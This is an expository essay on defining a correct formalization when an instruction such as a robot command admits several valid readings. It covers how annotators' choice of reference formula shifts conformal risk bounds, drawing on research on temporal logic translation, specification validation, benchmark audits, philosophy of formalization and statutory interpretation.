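# Defining a correct formalization when instructions admit several valid readings

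## Instructions, formal specifications and risk bounds

Formalization means turning a request in ordinary language into a formula or program that has one exact meaning. Robots need it because the software that plans a route, or proves a route safe, works on formulas and not on sentences. Writing such formulas takes training, so engineers increasingly hand the job to language models, and several research groups now attach a statistical bound to the result: the system will act on a wrong formula in at most, say, 5 percent of cases. They compute the bound from examples that somebody has labelled correct or incorrect. Usually that label is easy to give. Sometimes it is not, and Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give a robot instruction that shows why:

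> Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A.

A, B and C are regions the robot can enter. The last three words of the instruction are ambiguous. They may restrict only the trip to C, so that a robot heading for B can drive through A. Or they may restrict the whole task, so that the robot must avoid A whichever destination it picks. English grammar allows both. Each is a *reading* of the instruction, one definite meaning that determines which behaviours comply.

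### Two formulas for one sentence

Fushimi and colleagues write the two readings in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities, such as a robot's position, change over time. Only two of its operators matter here. *Eventually*, written F[0,10], means that something holds at some moment between second 0 and second 10. *Always*, written G[0,10], means that it holds at every moment in that span. Let the letter A stand for "the robot is in region A", and likewise for B and C, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The local reading, where the avoidance belongs to C alone, becomes

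F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)

and the global reading, where it covers the whole task, becomes

F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

Three trips show the difference. In each one the robot arrives within the ten seconds and visits no region other than those named.

| Trajectory | Local formula | Global formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To B, passing through A | satisfied | violated |
| To C, staying out of A | satisfied | satisfied |
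| To C, passing through A | violated | violated |

The formulas part ways only in the first row, and that row covers every case of disagreement there is: trips that reach B in time and enter A at some point during the ten seconds. If A is a wet floor, the choice of formula hardly matters. If people are working in A, it matters a great deal. (Both formulas also fix a detail that the sentence leaves open. The avoidance lasts the full ten seconds, so a robot that reaches C at second 4 and rolls into A at second 7 fails under either one.)

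Fushimi and colleagues' software keeps both formulas, weighting the local one 0.68 and the global one 0.32. The weights come from a grammatical parser's internal scores. They rank the candidates, but nobody has shown that 68 percent of people who type this sentence mean the local reading.

A planner given either formula can compute a route and prove that the route satisfies it, but the proof does not help a user who meant the other formula. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, contrasts formal verification, which gives a universal guarantee over an explicitly specified model, with conformal methods, which are statistical and give a probabilistic guarantee that depends on how the data arise. For a robot that takes spoken orders, verification covers the step from formula to behaviour, and the conformal bound covers the earlier step from sentence to formula.

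### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into sets of candidate answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes split conformal prediction, the version that most applications use. This method needs a *calibration set* of n inputs with their correct answers that were not used to train the model. It also needs a *score*, a function that takes an input and a candidate answer and returns a larger number the worse they fit together. For a translator, the score of a formula might be the share of repeated attempts that produced a different formula.

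The procedure computes the score of the correct answer in every calibration case and sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The *threshold* is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. For each new input, the system returns every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold. With 199 calibration cases and an α of 5 percent, the position is 0.95 × 200 = 190, so if no scores are tied, nine calibration scores lie above the threshold.

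The guarantee is that *coverage*, the probability that the returned set contains the correct answer, is at least 1 − α. This requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new case's correct answer is then equally likely to take any rank among the 200, so it falls among the lowest 190 with probability 190/200. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces large, unhelpful sets.

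Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Deployment can easily break the exchangeability assumption. Suppose a company calibrates its warehouse robot on instructions its engineers wrote, then lets visitors talk to it. The visitors' instructions are not exchangeable with the engineers', so the 95 percent figure is no longer justified.

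### Conformal risk control

A set of formulas is awkward for a robot, which has to act on one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from missed answers to any bounded loss that can only shrink as the system becomes more cautious. This allows a simpler design, in which the translator proposes a single formula and a score measures how suspect it looks. The system accepts the formula if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it *abstains*, meaning it returns no formalization. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme for temporal logic, and *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) adapts risk control to the synthesis of robot controllers.

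For accept-or-abstain systems the loss is 1 when the system accepts a wrong formula and 0 in every other case, including every abstention. Its expected value is the *joint risk*: the probability that an output is both accepted and wrong, counted over all inputs. To calibrate, one tries a threshold on the n calibration cases and counts the accepted errors, k. The general rule in *Conformal Risk Control* adds a small correction to the average loss on the calibration set, and for a loss that is always 0 or 1 it reduces to

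(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is now the risk budget. The system uses the loosest threshold that passes. With n = 199 and a budget of 5 percent, k + 1 may not exceed 10, so the rule allows at most 9 accepted errors. A tenth would bring the left side to 11/200, or 5.5 percent.

The extra 1 comes from counting the new case in the proof. If the new case came with its label, there would be 200 labelled cases, and the ideal threshold would be the loosest one that accepts at most 10 errors among them. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that it is an accepted error is at most 10/200, or 5 percent. Nobody can compute this ideal threshold, because the new label is unknown. But a threshold that accepts at most 9 errors among the 199 known cases accepts at most 10 among the 200, even if the new case is an error, so it is no looser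 than the ideal threshold. Tightening a threshold can only remove accepted errors, so the joint risk of this threshold is also at most 5 percent.

The last step requires a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that without this property, the procedure can fail by almost any amount. This is one reason the bound covers joint risk rather than the share of accepted formulas that are wrong, which is the figure a user would probably ask for. That share can rise when the threshold tightens, because the system may reject more good formulas than bad ones.

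The joint error rate can be much lower than the error rate among accepted formulas. Suppose the chosen threshold accepts 140 of the 199 calibration cases, and 9 of those 140 are errors. The joint error rate is 9/199, about 4.5 percent, but the error rate among accepted formulas is 9/140, about 6.4 percent. A system that accepted only 18 cases and got 9 of them wrong would pass the same test, even though half of its accepted formulas were wrong. Bayat and Jungers state this distinction for their own bound. Alongside the bound, they report how often the system issues a controller, because a system that always abstains has a joint risk of zero.

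With n calibration cases, the left side of the rule equals 1/(n + 1) even when no errors are accepted, so a 5 percent budget needs at least 19 cases. Tied scores make the rule harder to satisfy, because a threshold has to admit every case that shares a score. Wang and colleagues note that if the lowest group of tied scores contains too many errors, no usable threshold passes and the system abstains on everything.

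The 5 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) criticizes the usual coverage guarantee on this point, because an unlucky calibration set can leave a particular system with poor coverage. In the example, with 199 independent cases, no tied scores and enough errors to use up the allowance of nine, the true joint risk at the chosen threshold varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A single deployed system might well have a risk of 6 or 7 percent without contradicting the theorem.

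### Where the label enters

In the rule, the user chooses α, and n is a count of cases. Only k depends on a judgement about what the instructions meant, because someone has to decide whether the formula for each accepted calibration case was right. In practice, they usually decide by comparing the output with a *reference formula*, the single formula that the dataset records as correct. Wang and colleagues, for instance, count an output as an error if it is not equivalent to the reference.

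A hypothetical calibration set of 199 instructions shows how much this can matter. Some of the instructions have the same structure as the A/B/C sentence, and the translator returns the local formula for all of these. Two teams of annotators see the same instructions and outputs. For the instructions with this structure, one team records the local formula as the reference and the other records the global one, but they agree on everything else.

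| Threshold | Formulas accepted | Errors k, local references | (k + 1)/200 | Errors k, global references | (k + 1)/200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 60 | 2 | 1.5% | 3 | 2.0% |
| 0.20 | 110 | 6 | 3.5% | 9 | 5.0% |
| 0.30 | 140 | 9 | 5.0% | 17 | 9.0% |
| 0.40 | 165 | 14 | 7.5% | 24 | 12.5% |

With a 5 percent budget, the first team sets the threshold at 0.30 and the second at 0.20. Both can correctly state that the joint risk is at most 5 percent, and both use the same translator and the same formulas. If the first team ships its system to users who mean the global reading, then judging by the calibration data, about 17 in 199 inputs, or 8.5 percent, will lead to accepted formulas that the users would reject, some of which let the robot drive through A.

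The proof is still valid here. Exchangeability is a property of cases together with their labels, and the first team's cases can be exchangeable with future cases that the same team would label by the same habit. The theorem then holds whether or not the labels are right. The same is true of prediction sets. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that calibrating on noisy labels ensures coverage of those labels but not of the true ones. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, point out that when the labels come from a vote among experts, the guarantee applies to the result of the vote.

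The gap can be large in practice. The best measurement comes from text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions into database queries. Developers usually mark a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one example database. This test is lenient because two queries with different meanings can return the same result on that database. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used this test to calibrate accept-or-abstain systems with a 10 percent risk budget, then marked the same held-out answers by other standards. Under a stricter test, which compares results on several databases, the risk was 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points higher than under the single-database test. Two SQL experts, who did not know how either test had marked the answers, put the risk at 20.0 percent for one model and 17.2 percent for another.

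With a nominal bound of 10 percent, the risk was roughly twice that by the experts' judgments. The figures cover two models and a single round of generated answers. The exact level depends on how unjudged questions are treated, but the lenient test understated the risk under every treatment the researchers tried. The stricter test also often disagreed with the experts, who judged only a little over a third of the answers it rejected to be wrong, as well as 15 to 18 percent of those it accepted. Liu and colleagues trace many of the unfair rejections to underspecified questions and faulty reference queries.

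Label errors can make a bound too cautious as well as too optimistic. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from one annotator per image, which differed from the majority label of about 50 annotators on roughly 5 percent of images. They aimed for 90 percent coverage and got about 93 percent coverage of the majority label. Scattered errors make the correct answers look more surprising than they are, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. But when they relabelled the rarest class as the most common one in a synthetic test, coverage fell, and they prove that for any label noise there is some score function for which coverage suffers. In the accept-or-abstain rule, marking a good formula as wrong raises k and makes the system more cautious than necessary, while marking a bad formula as right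 lowers k and lets more errors through.

Annotators tend to resolve ambiguous instructions by convention rather than at random. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) audited four datasets that pair sentences with temporal-logic formulas, and found instructions of the form "first go to one place, then proceed to another and stay there". A strict reading forbids the robot from entering the second place before it has visited the first, while a looser reading allows it. Two of the datasets consistently recorded the looser formula. Saha and colleagues think the strict one is better, because a writer who includes "first" presumably means something by it, and they removed the 60 pairs, about 31 percent of the two datasets, where the readings diverge. They also observe that a translator trained on such data can learn the convention. Such a translator would show a low k on calibration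 cases from the same source, and the low k would partly measure how well it had learned that convention.

Some annotators do not follow a consistent convention. Wang and colleagues report that 114 instruction strings in their benchmark appear with conflicting reference formulas. A translator that always gives the same output for such a string will be marked wrong at least once, however well it handles English.

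These cases differ from plain mistakes. *ReasonSTL* (2026) describes a requirement that asks for a position within a given radius of a target, while the reference formula encodes a much narrower square box. A careful reviewer can correct that reference, and the bound computed afterwards means what it appears to mean. The A/B/C instruction can't be corrected this way, because a reviewer who checks either the local or the global formula against the sentence will find it defensible. Saha and colleagues note in their audit that labelling one of several plausible interpretations as correct adds information that the sentence does not contain. Yet the rule needs a 0 or a 1 for every accepted case before it can produce a threshold, so someone must decide whether a translator that returns the local formula has made an error when the dataset lists the global one.

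## When a formula is correct for a given reading

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a formula *sound* if every behaviour it admits is intended, and *complete* if it admits every intended behaviour. A behaviour is a trajectory for a robot, or an input paired with an output for a program. When the reading is known, a *correct* formula is both sound and complete, so it admits exactly the intended behaviours. If the text is ambiguous, the paper takes the intended behaviours to be those of the reading the user has in mind.

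For the A/B/C instruction, the local formula admits everything the global one does, plus trips to B through A. So if the user means the local reading, the global formula is sound but incomplete. The planner will do nothing the user objects to, but it may take a detour or find no route. If the user means the global reading, the local formula is complete but unsound, and the robot may drive through A. Both errors have a loss of 1 in the risk bound, although most users would mind the second more.

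### A formula that accepts every right answer

Unsound formulas can be hard to spot. Dai and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises. The task is to return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Positions count from 0, so the answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1. For [1, 2, 3], it is −1.

Let r be the output, let D(r) mean that the list drops at position r, and let L(r) mean that it drops nowhere after r. Here are three candidate formulas, with the input-output pairs that each admits:

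| Formula | [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → 1 (intended) | [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → −1 (not intended) | [1, 2, 3] → −1 (intended) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = −1 ∨ (D(r) ∧ L(r)) | admits | admits | admits | complete, unsound |
| D(r) ∧ L(r) | admits | rejects | rejects | sound, incomplete |
| (r = −1 ∧ no drop anywhere) ∨ (D(r) ∧ L(r)) | admits | rejects | admits | correct |

The first formula allows −1 for any list. Only a wrong answer can reveal this mistake, because a complete formula accepts every right answer. Dai and colleagues give the example of a buggy program that scans the list backwards and stops one position too early. The program incorrectly returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], and the first formula accepts that answer.

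### Equivalent formulas and rival formulas

The correct formula in the table can be written in many ways. For example, L(r) ∧ (r = −1 ∨ D(r)) looks different but admits the same pairs. Similarly, "always not A" and "not eventually A" are interchangeable in the robot's formula. These formulas are *equivalent*, so the user is equally well served by any of them. A scorer that compared text would mark most of them wrong, so Wang and colleagues test for equivalence instead.

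The local and global formulas express different requirements, so neither can be rewritten as the other. Each is correct for its own reading and incorrect for the other. An instruction can have several correct formulas because they are equivalent or because they match different readings, but only the second case causes trouble for a risk bound.

A program can often check whether two formulas are equivalent by using a solver, a tool that searches for values satisfying a formula. The solver looks for a behaviour that one formula admits and the other rejects. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent. For the robot's two formulas, it would find a trip to B through A, which shows that they differ. The search does not always finish. No procedure settles every such question in the richer logics, and in practice solvers sometimes run out of time.

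Comparing a formula with the user's intention itself is harder in principle, because the solver needs two formulas and the intention is not a formula. Only the user knows which behaviours the intention covers. Writing it down formally would produce another formalization that someone would have to check. Test cases have the same problem, since whoever wrote the expected outputs had already chosen a reading.

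### Agreement as a substitute for checking

One workaround is to ask a model for many formulas and keep the most common one, counting equivalent formulas together. This fails on the list task because Qwen3.6-Flash repeats the same mistake. In 30 attempts, it gave the unsound formula 8 times and the correct one only 5 times.

Dai and colleagues try to make repeated mistakes less likely by having the model write the formula in two artificial languages. Their software first collects ten attempts at the task, or seeds. It cuts the seeds into fragments in two different ways and uses each set of fragments as the vocabulary of a small language. It chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every seed, but the expressions are built up differently. The model then writes ten candidates in each language, and the software accepts a candidate if a solver proves it equivalent to one from the other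 language. Dai and colleagues call such pairs *contrapuntal*.

They tested this on HumanEval+ (161 tasks) and the harder LiveCodeBench (175 tasks). Neither benchmark has reference formulas, so they judged a formula complete if it admitted the outputs of a trusted program, and sound if it rejected at least one wrong output from each of a set of buggy programs. The table gives the percentage of accepted formulas that passed both tests. In round-trip checking, the model translates a formula into English and back, and the formula is accepted if the result is equivalent to the original.

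| Benchmark and model | Majority vote | Round trip | Two languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 35.6 | 23.8 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 58.8 | 53.6 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 62.7 | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 26.4 | 10.8 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 43.7 | 32.6 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 57.9 | 41.1 | 63.9 |

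The two-language method does best in five of the six rows. The paper's reported gains, 12.0 percent on HumanEval+ and 42.9 percent on LiveCodeBench, are relative improvements over the best competing method, not percentage points. Roughly a third to a half of the accepted formulas still fail. Some of these failures are solver timeouts. If up to a fifth of the right answers are allowed to go unresolved, the 68.8 in the third row rises to 81.3.

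The method also returned formulas for far fewer tasks than majority voting did, 29.8 percent against 73.3 percent on HumanEval+ and 8.8 percent against 48.8 percent on LiveCodeBench. But most of the extra formulas from majority voting must be wrong, because only 39.2 percent of HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks had even one correct formula among the seeds.

The second language seems to reduce shared errors, though only slightly on the easier benchmark. When two candidates were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2 percent of the time if both used ordinary logic and 21.9 percent if they used different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1 to 5.7 percent. Agreement across the two languages is useful evidence, and a translator could use it as a score, but bounding the error rate still requires a labeled calibration set.

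Agreement among candidates cannot settle which of several valid readings is intended. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the description does not specify the result when the word to be rotated is empty. In one artificial language, eight of ten candidates required False for that case. In the other, all ten required True, as does the benchmark. More sampling would not resolve the difference, because neither group misunderstood the task.

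### How often reference formulas are wrong

If programs cannot check a formula against an intention, people have to, and they make mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, counted these mistakes in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 HumanEval tasks for Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Each task pairs an English description with a reference specification written by a person. The system being tested writes its own specification from the English and must then prove it equivalent to the reference.

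Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove two specifications equivalent had to say whether one was erroneous or both were defensible readings of the description. The researchers merged the results of Claude's three runs into one verdict per task, inspected them by hand, and used the other two agents as a check. The CLEVER team then reviewed the findings and accepted all of them.

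The references were faulty in 80 of the 161 tasks. In 65 the reference was sound and an agent matched it, and in 13 it was sound but Claude's specifications followed a different valid reading. (Of the last three tasks, Claude failed on two, and one has a faulty helper function.) The 80 faulty references break down as follows, with three of them appearing in two rows:

| Fault | References | Example |
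| --- | --- | --- |
| Departs from the description | 21 | selects the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| Omits a required constraint | 8 | never requires the digits to be binary |
| Omits an edge case | 4 | leaves the empty string unconstrained |
| Adds a restriction | 2 | sets a tolerance too tight for a rounded answer |
| Slips in the Lean encoding | 48 | missing brackets make a requirement empty |

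Sosso and colleagues did not record whether each reference was too strong or too weak. They infer from the type of fault that 17 are too weak, namely the 12 with omissions and 5 of those with encoding slips. Only 2 are labelled over-restrictive, and one of those is in effect too weak. Its extra check is in the "if" half of an if-then statement, so an output can satisfy the specification by failing the check.

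The other encoding slips make some references too strict and others too weak. The most common slip, found in 15 references, is confusing "P and Q" with "if P then Q". One reference has "the modulus is positive and" where it should have "if the modulus is positive, then", so no program can satisfy it when the modulus is 0. Another has "if P then Q" where it should have "P and Q", so every program satisfies it.

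Proving a program correct against a reference often doesn't reveal that the reference is too weak, because weak requirements are easy to meet. Claude proved programs correct for 13 of the 17 tasks with weak references, compared with 21 of the other 64 flawed tasks.

These faults would badly distort a calibration set. Claude wrote a specification that the audit counts as valid for 159 of the 161 tasks, but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. Validity here is mostly the agents' own judgement. Scoring against the references would count most of the shortfall as translator error. Repairing the references would remove much of the shortfall, but not all of it. On the 80 tasks with sound references, Claude wrote valid specifications for 78, and 65 matched. The 13 valid specifications that did not match are rival readings. In one, the reference accepts the output list in any order, while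 Claude's version keeps the order of the input. When asked to list every admissible reading of the tasks it had not yet matched, Claude produced 290 candidates, only 15 of which matched a reference.

CLEVER's equivalence proof also has a loophole. Its theorem requires that a program satisfy one specification on all inputs if and only if it satisfies the other. This is trivially true when no program can satisfy either, and Claude proved two such equivalences. Comparing the specifications input by input would close the loophole.

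The distinction between a faulty reference and a rival reading is less clear than the counts make it look. All three agents reported rival readings in only 8 of the 13 tasks, and GPT-5.4 called the reference erroneous in 5. Sosso and colleagues also classify one reference both ways. The task asks for a string with upper and lower case swapped, but the reference requires only that each output letter have the opposite case, so it would accept "qZZZZ" for "Hello". They list this among the 21 departures from the description, and elsewhere call it an uncommon but defensible reading.

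### What philosophers require of a formalization

Philosophers of logic have looked for criteria that would settle such disputes. In *Adequate formalization*, Baumgartner and Lampert (2008) require a formula to be true and false under the same conditions as the sentence, whatever values its symbols take. The sentence's truth conditions are judged informally. This test rules out p ∨ q for "Cameron is a mother or Cameron is a woman", because p can be true while q is false, but nobody can be a mother without being a woman on the ordinary meaning they assume. They instead split "mother" into "has a child" and "is a woman".

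A formula equivalent to one that passes the first step will generally pass too, so Baumgartner and Lampert add a second step to choose the formula closest to the sentence's wording. This removes pointless variants, such as those with double negations. It does not guarantee a single formula, and they say a text may have many adequate formalizations or none.

Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, object that this kind of semantic analysis creates more problems than it solves, and prefer to judge a formula by the inferences it supports. Reinmuth (2020), in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, quotes two principles from their later work: a formula must not make valid any argument that speakers would reject, and it is better if it makes valid more of the arguments they accept. These principles cannot distinguish between equivalent formulas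 either, so Peregrin and Svoboda also rely on grammatical resemblance.

Non-equivalent formulas are the real test. Reinmuth discusses the sentence "Every head of a horse is a head of an animal", which has two candidates:

- ∀x(∃y(Hy ∧ Ixy) → ∃y(Jy ∧ Ixy)): whatever is a head of some horse is a head of some animal.
- ∀x(Hx ∧ ∃y Iyx → Jx ∧ ∃y Iyx): every horse that has a head is an animal that has a head.

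The second formula implies the first, but the first does not imply the second if a horse could share its head with another creature. The philosopher Georg Brun proposed a rule under which two formulas can both be adequate only if they are equivalent, one represents more of the sentence's structure than the other, or a third adequate formula represents more than both. By this rule at least one of the horse formulas is inadequate, but as Brun concedes, the rule does not determine which. Reinmuth finds that judging whole arguments does not clearly settle the choice either, and suggests looking at the individual steps by which people reason from the sentence, which favours the first formula.

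None of these tests determines which formula is correct for the robot instruction. Brun's rule forbids accepting both the local and the global formula, but does not determine which one to accept. In the inferential test, the argument "The robot obeyed the instruction, so it stayed out of A" is valid under the global formula but not under the local one, and whether a speaker accepts it depends on how that speaker understood the instruction. Baumgartner and Lampert make this dependence part of their criterion. They hold that a formula is adequate only relative to an interpretation of the text, and that logic cannot clarify what informal judgement leaves undetermined.

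## Which readings of an instruction count as valid

If a formula is adequate only relative to an interpretation, someone has to specify which interpretations a translator may adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) defines ambiguity as having several legitimate interpretations in a language. The definition includes the word "legitimate" because a sign can in principle have almost any interpretation. Applying it requires distinguishing ambiguity from other reasons two formulas might differ, and then choosing a standard of legitimacy.

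### Ambiguity and three things that resemble it

"Wait at the bank" is *ambiguous* because it has two separate meanings, one about rivers and one about money. The A/B/C instruction is also ambiguous, but its two meanings come from how the words group together.

"Bring me a filet mignon" is *underspecified*. The sentence has one clear meaning, but it leaves out whether the meat should be cooked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a restaurant customer who got it raw would protest "that's not what I meant", but a butcher's customer would not.

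"Stay near the wall" is *vague* because "near" has no exact limit. Half a meter is near and fifty meters is not, but some distances in between are borderline.

If the instruction is "Avoid A" and the formula sends the robot into A, that is a plain *misreading*.

A short test separates misreading, ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification. The first step is to put each competing formula into plain words and ask a competent speaker whether the sentence can mean that. If not, the formula is a misreading. If both formulas pass, the next step is to describe a behaviour on which they disagree and check whether it can be true, using the same words both times, that the robot did what the sentence asks and also did not. If so, the sentence is ambiguous. If not, the last step is to tell the speaker exactly what the robot did. If it is still unclear whether the words apply, they are vague. If they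 clearly apply and the only complaint concerns something the speaker left out, the instruction is underspecified.

| Instruction | Competing formulas | Result | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait at the bank | riverside; bank branch | "It waited at the bank, but not at the bank" can be true | ambiguous |
| Bring me a filet mignon | cooked only; cooked or raw | a raw one is clearly a filet mignon | underspecified |
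| Stay near the wall | within 2 m; within 3 m | exact measurement leaves 2.5 m unclear | vague |
| Avoid A | stay out of A; enter A | no competent speaker accepts the second formula | misreading |

The contradiction test works badly when one meaning includes the other. "Dog" can mean the species or only its males, and "that dog isn't a dog" sounds false even of a female. The A/B/C instruction has the same problem, because every trip that satisfies the global formula also satisfies the local one. A test based on ellipsis helps here. "I have an aunt and so does she" is fine if one aunt is a mother's sister and the other a father's sister, because "aunt" is general rather than ambiguous. But "Robot 1 must reach B or reach C while avoiding A, and so must Robot 2" seems to require the same reading for both robots. That suggests the instruction has two meanings, though not every speaker will share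 this judgement. Gillon's *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990) also uses separate tests for ambiguity, vagueness and generality.

The number of candidate formulas depends on whether the instruction is ambiguous, vague or underspecified. An ambiguous instruction usually gives a short list. A vague one gives a formula for every possible cut-off, so the list has no natural end. An underspecified one has a literal formula that accepts any value for the missing detail, which is correct if the speaker doesn't care about the value. If she does care, each value gives a different candidate.

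When an instruction leaves something out, people sometimes fill the gap in the same way. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues asked people to label sentences X or Y according to a category that the instruction didn't name. Two labelled examples fitted two categories equally well. People mostly scored about 50 percent, which is chance, but they all answered correctly when the category was negation.

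Unclear requirements in real documents are rarely labeled as ambiguous or underspecified. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that formalized each of 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine five times and used a solver to compare the results. The attempts conflicted on 12 requirements. One recurring cause was a pair of overlapping ranges, "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which air-detection threshold applies at exactly 200. The paper calls this ambiguity, but underspecification seems the better name, because the writer needed to state which range includes 200. After the system reworded the requirements with the solver's help, no conflicts remained. This shows that repeated formalizations of the new wording agree, but not that they put 200 in the range the engineers intended.

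### Three standards of validity

Suppose a warehouse supervisor types the A/B/C instruction just after someone has spilled oil in A. She wants the robot to stay out of A on any route. A colleague reading over her shoulder can't tell whether the condition covers the trip to B. Under the site's command manual, a condition at the end of a command applies only to the task right before it. Three standards of validity then give three different sets of readings:

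| Standard | Valid readings | Local formula | Global formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the speaker had in mind | global | wrong | right |
| What a competent hearer could reasonably take the words to mean | local and global | right | right |
| What an authority or convention rules | local | right | wrong |

Courts argue over the same choice. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lockhart v. United States* (2016) concerned a sentencing law built like the robot instruction, with a list of three kinds of sexual offense followed by the phrase "involving a minor or ward". Avondale Lockhart had a state conviction for abusing an adult, so he faced a ten-year minimum sentence unless the phrase covered the whole list. The majority relied on the rule of the last antecedent, a convention that a closing phrase normally modifies only the item next to it. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan appealed to how ordinary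 people would understand the phrase and to what Congress had intended.

The case for the speaker's standard is that people give instructions to get what they want. If the robot drives through the oil, it has failed the supervisor, even if its reading of the instruction is defensible. Kagan cites a Senate report that described the listed offenses as violations of "any State child abuse law", and argues that the Court must carry out Congress's choices whether or not it understands the reasons.

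The speaker's standard is hard to apply because intentions are not in the text. The majority had the report and still took its phrase to be an incomplete description of the law. The standard also makes the measured error rate depend partly on the supervisor's typing. If she types C when she means D, every faithful translation of her words counts as an error.

This standard also gives no clear answer when the speaker had not decided between readings. Suppose the supervisor thought only about the trip to C and never considered whether a robot heading for B could cross A. Dai and colleagues define correctness by the reading the user has in mind, but she had none in mind on this question. One could ask what she would have said if someone had raised it, but her answer might depend on whether they mentioned the oil. One could also accept every reading she has not ruled out.

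Accepting both readings makes more sense when the speaker left the matter open on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that legislators have reasons to do this. Open wording lets the law adapt to later circumstances, and it helps a bill pass because each drafter can read it as they prefer. A legislature that wants flexibility has delegated the choice, so a judge who picks either reading follows its wishes. But drafters who each had a different meaning in mind have not delegated the choice, and neither has a supervisor who never thought about the question.

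The hearer's standard relies on public evidence, so annotators can apply it without meeting the speaker, and they won't fault a translator for missing something that nobody could have found in the words. Kagan gives the example of a friend who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie". Everyone would understand that the actor must be from that film too. Saha and colleagues prefer the strict reading of "first go to one place" because of a similar expectation about speakers, the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which says that people should give as much information as the occasion needs.

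But competent hearers can disagree about which reading is obvious. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the US Supreme Court, reports that both sides in *Lockhart* considered an instruction to a baseball scout to find a catcher, a shortstop or a pitcher from the Kansas City Royals. The majority thought it natural to look for catchers and shortstops on any team, while Justice Kagan thought it obvious that all three had to be Royals.

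He et al. propose that an interpreter is reasonable if its strategy relies on the text of the rules, has legal or practical support, and involves no contradictory reasoning. They treated five open-weight language models as a panel of such interpreters and asked them whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. Many of these 20 rules are very broad, such as one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", so vagueness probably explains much of the disagreement.

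When He and colleagues told all five models to use the same strategy on the five most disputed rules, such as reading a rule narrowly or by its purpose, the models generally agreed more. Some strategies increased agreement much more than others. The main argument for convention is that it can give one answer, and an authority can publish it before anyone gives an instruction. In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), Scalia applied one such convention, the last-antecedent rule, to a disability law. The law firm Wiggin and Dana recounts his illustration, in which parents leave a teenage son at home and forbid him to hold a party or do anything else "that damages the house". Under the last-antecedent rule, the parents have forbidden even a party that does no damage.

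However, conventions conflict. *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent* (2022) finds that authorities state the rule with varying strength. The majority in *Lockhart* conceded that other signs of meaning can override it. Kagan invoked a rival convention, the series-qualifier canon, under which a modifier after a simple parallel list normally applies to the whole list. "Reach B or reach C" is such a list, so the canon supports the global reading, whereas the last-antecedent rule supports the local one. Adams Drafting's *Another Syntactic-Ambiguity Cautionary Tale (As If We Really Needed One)* calls the last-antecedent rule "a convenient fiction" that people set aside when it is inconvenient. The warehouse manual avoids the conflict by specifying one rule, but the supervisor may never have read the manual.

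For most calibration sets, the hearer's standard is the workable one, because annotators see the sentence but rarely have access to the speaker. They can use it to establish that the local and global readings are both candidates, but not which one this supervisor meant. A site that wants to use its manual to settle the reading has to make sure that its users know the manual.
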